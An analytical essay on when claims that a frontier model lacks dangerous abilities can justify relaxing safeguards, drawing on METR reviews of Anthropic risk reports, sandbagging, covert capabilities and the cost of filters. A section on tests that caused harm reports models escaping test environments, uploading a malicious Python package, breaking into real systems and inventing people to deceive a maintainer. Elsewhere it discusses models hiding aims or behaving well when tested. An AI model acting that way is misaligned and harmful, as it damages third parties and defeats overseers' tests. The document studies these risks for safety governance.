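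In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But if the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low because they were below it, and would have needed another argument.

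METR based its view on a much deeper investigation than in May. From August to October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data about training, and interviews with researchers. METR used these to make the estimate mentioned earlier that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

The benchmark data alone could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A relatively slow period before October 2025 could also have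 made the later increase look bigger.

Outsiders who follow only released models would have seen weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that those models' scores could be explained by a single jump when the Mythos models appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump a less convincing explanation.

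Trends are also slow to reflect change. In February, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for a year. According to METR's later analysis, the faster period had begun four months before that estimate. METR thought factors other than AI probably explained much of the increase at first, so AI may not yet have been contributing much to it in February. Still, anyone who used the steady trend as evidence of weakness was relying on a pattern that had probably already ended.

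Staff surveys were used again, this time as evidence of speed. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even a speedup of that size would not mean that the company's models were improving 12 times as fast, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

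Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, worked out roughly how the two speeds could be related:

1. A model's capabilities depend on better algorithms as well as on training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
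3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the pace takes still more help from AI. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times.

On this model, a company could be progressing twice as fast when its staff work 12 times as fast. The median estimate in the February survey was much lower, at a 100% increase in productivity, or people working twice as fast. On similar assumptions, and leaving out the third step, that would have sped up overall progress by only about 20% to 30%. Productivity surveys can therefore help a company judge how near it is to the threshold, but the result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested well.

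Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said that it did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to the company's share prospectus. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

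Readers outside Anthropic cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since the danger here is that AI progress becomes too fast, but the redactions leave the public with a well-informed reviewer's conclusion and only part of the evidence for it. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

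### Could the model hide what the tests are looking for?

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models rose during 2026. In February it was "very low but not negligible". In an April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "low".

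The August argument has eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities a model would need to pursue hidden aims without its developer noticing. This is an incapability claim, and several of the other claims depend on it.

| Anthropic's claim | How it depends on weak covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | The company may know about only the part that the model did not hide |
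| Severe misalignment across a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely | Part of the support is an assessment that a sufficiently capable model could mislead |
| The expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | A model might behave well whenever it suspected a test |
| Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm | Monitoring works less well against a model that can conceal what it is doing |

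A thorough search that finds no bad aims is very reassuring if the model cannot hide them, but worthless if the model can hide them perfectly, because the search would then find nothing whether or not they existed. Suppose that before the search there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. The search never raises a false alarm, but it misses 5% of misaligned models that cannot hide their aims and all of those that can.

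Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6% if the model certainly cannot hide its aims. The result lowers it only to about 1.6% if there is a 10% chance that the model can hide them, and to about 5.5% if there is a 50% chance. Even a 10% chance of covert capabilities therefore almost triples the remaining risk. The example also shows that Anthropic could consistently call strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely", but it would need a low starting probability of misalignment or evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unable to hide its aims.

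Anthropic also cites as evidence its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, and an analysis of how it trained the models in question. Earlier models were weaker and presumably worse at hiding things, so their good behaviour is easier to trust, but it is weaker evidence about a successor that may have abilities they lacked.

In February, Anthropic had given the incapability claim less prominence. It put its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment first, then argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment. It also argued that the model had little ability to do complex reasoning without writing it down. Moving the incapability claim to the front makes it easier to see how much depends on it.

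The assessment had also missed misbehaviour that a model would not need exceptional skill to hide. In its March review, METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and thought there might be more. It was also concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. This does not show that Opus 4.6 was deliberately hiding anything, but it does mean that the assessment's miss rate was above zero, even for fairly minor problems in a weaker model.

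Tests of covert capabilities have the circular problem described in the discussion of sandbagging. Evidence from tasks that a model has no apparent reason to fail can help. A model that repeatedly loses track of long, ordinary assignments would probably also have trouble carrying out a long, secret plan. But this evidence becomes weaker as models get more reliable at ordinary work, and it is less relevant to concealment that takes little planning.

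Anthropic acknowledged these doubts in the report, where the first limitation it listed was that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. It also warned that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that awareness of tests might be more common than it thought, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which could catch mistakes in the reasoning but cannot remove the doubt about whether a Claude model would reveal its own hidden abilities.

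In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

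METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not include the internal data that METR used to study the pace of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions did not change during the company's review. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

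That makes the incapability claim more important, because weaker monitoring offers less protection if the claim is wrong. Limited capability is also METR's main reason for thinking that a misaligned model could not do catastrophic harm, and a large part of Anthropic's reason for trusting the assessment that found no severe misalignment. If the models are more capable than they appear, both reasons become weaker.

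## Deciding what an incapability claim may license

Even after thorough testing, a model may be more capable than it looks. The developer has to decide whether the chance of that is small enough to justify leaving off a filter, ending the monitoring of its own staff's use of the model, or publishing the weights. People who agree about the test results may still disagree about this decision, because they differ over how much a model's failure on a test proves and over whether it would be worse to keep an unnecessary safeguard or to drop a necessary one.

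### Enough for weak systems, a component for strong ones

When the AI Security Institute presented the cyber template in 2024, it considered an inability argument of this type good enough for a system with low capabilities. For a system with medium capabilities, it expected that the developer would also have to show that safeguards prevent misuse. For one with high capabilities, it expected that the developer would have to allow for the possibility that the system might sandbag or try to get around the safeguards.

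The case for lighter safeguards is hard to dispute for very weak systems, because only a very large error in the tests would make it wrong. Suppose a model can do hacking tasks that take a person five minutes, and the feared attack takes 40 hours of skilled work. The model could carry out the attack only if the test understated its time horizon by a factor of 480. When AISI raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' measured horizon grew by a factor of about seven. An error of that size would reverse the conclusion for a model with a horizon of ten hours, but not for one with a horizon of five minutes.

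AISI also expected later safety cases to still include claims of inability. A developer that relies on filters to stop misuse still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Adding safeguards therefore doesn't let a developer stop testing, though it can narrow the claim the developer has to support. Testing whether a model can get past a particular monitor is much easier than testing whether it can do anything catastrophic.

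This position gives developers the least guidance when a model is close to a capability threshold, which is when they need it most. Leading models are no longer far below the thresholds for hacking, and Astra has reached OpenAI's highest one. An incapability claim may still be enough for small models, or for a harm that requires something a strong model is plainly bad at. But AISI did not name a score at which the argument stops being sufficient, so two developers could both accept its position and set very different cutoffs.

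### Why testing before release may not be enough

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies tend to test at the wrong time. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the danger is mostly to the people who buy it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Withdrawing a model from public use stops customers misusing it, but thieves can still take the weights.

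METR calls capability testing before release likely necessary, but it also wants companies to test earlier, at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. A sound incapability claim made early enough would address much of the objection, because a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon would not help a thief make one. As with an open release, the claim would have to hold for anything a thief could do with the weights. But a test in the week before launch cannot justify the light safeguards a company used during the previous six months.

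Testers have been careful not to present their results as permission to release a model. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 that the findings should not be taken to indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. Two months later, METR thought large-scale risks from GPT-4.5 were low, but said this belief came mainly from its general understanding of current models. It did not think the tests alone could rule out such risks, according to a copy of its report on the Longterm Wiki.

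In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the AI risk research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a deeper objection. They argue that tests can establish only a lower limit on a model's abilities. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

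Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could work in principle for misuse by people. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at finding ways to use the model, and the developer would have to keep the weights secure so that attackers could not catch up. They thought testers in 2024 were far below this standard, though they expected testers to outdo amateurs more easily than states.

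They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, because the testers would then have to be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the model is at using them. Developers hope that a weaker ability will appear first and warn them of a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous ability may follow before the next test, or that one breakthrough may produce both at once.

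Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests don't prove incapability, but they go too far in denying that such tests are strong evidence. Failure after thorough fine-tuning can be strong evidence, as the sandbagging experiments suggest. The GPT-4 Turbo result is a good reason to demand better elicitation and a wide margin, rather than to ignore every failure. But this reply covers only tasks for which people can supply good examples. The objection is still largely unanswered for new kinds of attack, or for a model that may use its abilities better than its testers can.

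### The safety engineers' objection

People who build aircraft and nuclear plants would not normally base a high-stakes decision on tests of a finished product whose workings they did not understand. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply this view to AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. Testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is one of many steps. They argue that too many AI safety cases show only that the developer looked for problems at release and found none. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case raised a similar objection.

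Feakins and colleagues propose that developers manage risk from before training until they retire the system. A developer would first try to remove the hazard, then reduce whatever risk it could not remove, and record each step. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For biological weapons, this might mean changing the training data, training the model to refuse, and adding further guardrails because refusals are imperfect.

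One reply is that engineers know how a propeller works, whereas nobody can yet tell from a large model's design what it can do. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. A regulator that accepted only evidence from design might therefore be asking for something that doesn't exist.

But evidence from development can make a test more convincing. In the earlier worked example, a failed test lowered the estimated chance that a model was capable from 30% to about 4%. If the developer had removed so much dangerous material from the training data that the starting estimate was 10%, the same failure would have lowered it to about 1%. The developer would have to show that the removal worked and that a user could not easily put the knowledge back.

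The amount of evidence needed also depends on what could go wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that standards for car electronics and aircraft software tie the required rigour to the level of risk, and that no such standard exists for frontier AI. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves when to stop looking for problems. Outside tests might be enough to decide whether a model needs a filter against minor fraud, even if they are not enough to decide whether it needs protection against causing thousands of deaths.

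### What too much caution costs

Safeguards also do harm, mostly to people who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI prepared stronger protections for Astra, company vice president Amelia Glaese said they might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). The company had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. If it had imposed the same restrictions on a model too weak to need them, they would have disrupted users' work without making anyone safer.

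When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of these but also 1% of the rest. It will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the people it blocks may be defenders, since a security engineer who checks a network for flaws asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

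Strong protection also takes people away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new product features until teams met set goals. That effort responded to real dangers from more capable models, but it gives an idea of how much work a company might waste by protecting a weak model just as strongly.

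Delay can make patients, scientists or businesses wait longer for a useful model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British economic output. A filter on one model puts only a tiny part of this at risk. The committee also thinks that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so some safeguards may increase the benefits.

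A developer can often reduce these drawbacks without removing the protection for everyone. Anthropic, for example, gives some early partners model versions with weaker cyber safeguards so that they can do defensive work. The company must then check who the partners are and how they protect their access, but this burden is smaller than the harm of leaving defenders without the model.

### Comparing the two mistakes

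A developer can make two mistakes: dropping safeguards from a capable model, which risks harm, or keeping them on a weak model, which incurs their cost unnecessarily. The simplest rule for weighing these mistakes is to keep the safeguards when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model is capable, *L* is the expected loss if it is capable and unprotected, and *C* is the cost of safeguards that would avert the loss.

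Suppose the loss would be 1,000 units and the safeguards cost 20.

| Chance that the model is capable | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 190 | 20 | Keep them |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | Keep them |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | Drop them |

At 4%, the developer should keep the safeguards even though the model is almost certainly harmless. Showing that a model is "probably too weak" therefore isn't enough to justify dropping them. With these numbers, the developer would have to be more than 98% sure that the model is too weak.

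The rule also explains why people who read the same test report can reach different decisions. Someone who thinks the loss would be 100 units should drop the safeguards at any chance below 20%, while someone who thinks it would be 10,000 should keep them unless the chance is below 0.2%. They would be disagreeing about the harm, and more tests of the model would not settle that unless the results were overwhelming.

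### What the calculation leaves out

The loss of 1,000 units is an average that should already account for the chance that, even if the model is capable, no harmful user appears, or one tries and fails. Discounting for that chance again would understate the danger.

Safeguards may also fail. If they prevent only 40% of the loss, then at a 4% chance of capability they save an expected 16 units and cost 20, so the rule favours dropping them. But without them the expected loss is 40 units, which may be more than the release is worth. In that case, the developer could improve the safeguards or hold back the model.

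The developer can also adopt only some of the safeguards. At a 1% chance, the full set costs 20 units and prevents an expected loss of only 10, so it is not worth having. A simple monitor that costs 2 units and prevents half of that loss would save 5, so it is still worthwhile.

The developer can also pay for more evidence. If there is a 4% chance that the model is capable, keeping the safeguards costs 20 units. Suppose the developer could run another, independent test that misses 10% of capable models, and would drop the safeguards only if the model failed. There is a 3.6% chance that the test would find the model capable, and the developer would then pay 20 units to keep the safeguards. There is a 0.4% chance that the test would miss a capable model, and the developer would then lose 1,000. The average cost is about 4.7 units, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 15.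 If it would miss the same capable models as the first test, it is worth nothing.

This calculation assumes that the developer counts everybody's losses. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, a 4% chance of losing 1,000 units has an expected cost to it of 4 units rather than 40, and it saves money by dropping safeguards that society should want it to keep. Liability can reduce this gap, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

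Small risks add up across releases as well. If twenty models each have an independent 1% chance of being capable, the chance that at least one is capable is about 18%. Even if every developer follows the rule correctly, the total risk might still be more than a society is willing to accept.

The rule stops being useful for the very worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that if the possible harm includes the end of humanity, its severity could be treated as infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh any cost. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer stops adding safeguards only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

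This rule is stricter than comparing averages. At a 1% chance, safeguards that cost 20 units avert an expected loss of 10, so they cost twice what they save. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times what they save, the developer could drop them only if the chance fell below about 0.7%. But the principle doesn't remove the problem of infinite harm, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite saving. Somebody still has to decide what chance of catastrophe is low enough, and a developer that profits from the release should not decide alone.

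### Precaution without proof of danger

By 2025, nine developers had safety policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic and OpenAI soon had to apply their policies to models that might be dangerous but had not been shown to be, which is the case the expected-loss rule handles best.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The new restrictions on use were narrow and mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most customers had little reason to notice them. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the lower standard.

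OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards its policy requires at that level.

Both companies acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof of danger, as the rule recommends when the possible loss is much greater than the burden of protection. Their decisions also show that an incapability claim can fail without anyone showing that the model is capable.

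"Unable to rule out" is still a vague standard, because a developer can never rule anything out completely. In the example above, the safeguards are worth keeping if there is more than a 2% chance that the system has the ability, far below the 50% cut-off in Anthropic's staff survey. A developer should therefore state in advance roughly how low the probability must be for the ability to count as ruled out.

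### Tests that caused harm

A developer cannot rely on an incapability claim while still running the tests meant to establish it. Testing is also unusually dangerous, because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see its full ability. In the summer of 2026, several tests ended in attacks on real organisations.

The causes differed. In July, OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and break into Hugging Face. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. This led to four incidents, at least one of them in January, months before the OpenAI break-in. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

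The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately turned on internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, in which the developers' misuse filters were also off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

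AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced, so the permission still applied to later models. The original judgement may have rested as much on trust in the models' behaviour as on their weakness, since AISI also said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed instructions against misusing the internet or deceiving people.

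In the first three incidents Anthropic reported, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A developer could have correctly concluded that a model could not break into a well-defended network and still have been wrong to leave it unsupervised on the open internet.

Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three of those incidents. But if testers had left such filters on, they would have been measuring the filters as well as the model. The solution is to switch off the protections that hide a model's ability and strengthen the ones around the model.

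Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a hardened environment without internet access by default. They should check that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task the intended way may look for another way. They should tell the model what it must not do, not just that it has no internet access. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes outside its permitted targets. AISI has also announced real-time monitoring and finer control over what its test systems can reach.

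If real users will have internet access, a model's failure on a test without it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Testers can partly make up for this by supplying the tools the model would have downloaded, or local copies of useful websites. Where they cannot, the developer should widen its safety margin instead of reopening the connection by default.

### What Europe asks and what British MPs want

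Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that allows for underelicitation, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and the possibility that people get around the safeguards.

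These are the main ways an incapability claim can be wrong, so a developer that followed the code carefully would avoid many bad decisions. But under the code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and choose a suitable margin, so two signatories could test equally well and still make opposite decisions about the same model.

Britain relies much more on companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth*, which a House of Commons committee published in November 2026, points out that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company's assessment.

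The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations to close them. Several bear directly on incapability claims:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- No system exists for independent verification of their claims.
- Controls on training and internal use are too weak.
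- The authorities lack powers to restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient.

The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that Prime Minister Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles in a debate on 30 November.

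Independent verification will achieve little if companies make claims that nobody can check, such as that their risk is "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence first, so that other scientists can judge it. Her employer, METR, carries out such investigations, but her point is a good one.

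An incapability claim is easier to check when it specifies the checkpoint, the tasks it failed, the amount of fine-tuning and the token budget, because another team can then try to reproduce the result. The company should report results both with and without safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends. Readers need the results with safeguards to judge how well the protections work, and the results without them to tell whether the model lacks the ability or is refusing to use it.

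### Matching the relaxation to the evidence

The table below synthesizes the evidence and arguments on all sides. No company or regulator has adopted it as a standard. Each row concerns one stated harm, and relaxing safeguards against that harm does not justify relaxing them against others. The greater the possible loss, the stronger the evidence a developer should have before moving down a row.

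| Evidence that the model lacks the ability | What the developer may relax | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testing has not finished | Only the refusals and filters that would hide the model's ability from testers | A sealed environment, limits on internet access and live monitoring |
| Low scores with little elicitation, or tests the model has saturated | Nothing | The safeguards it would use for a capable model |
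| Repeated failure after strong elicitation, but a narrow margin or no good check for sandbagging | The most disruptive filters, for vetted users only | Filters for everyone else, monitoring and security for the weights |
| Failure by a wide margin, including after fine-tuning on close proxies, with independent review and an expiry date | Filters against that harm in a hosted service | Basic monitoring, security for the weights, and filters that are ready to switch back on |
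| All of the above for internal use, with evidence that the model could not sabotage the company's work even without oversight | Close review of routine work by the model | Access limits, records of what it did, and spot checks |
| A very wide margin that should survive later tools and retraining by strangers, with little added danger beyond models already freely available | Control of the weights, through open release | Nothing it can enforce on other people's copies, so it should decide as if it could never restore a safeguard |
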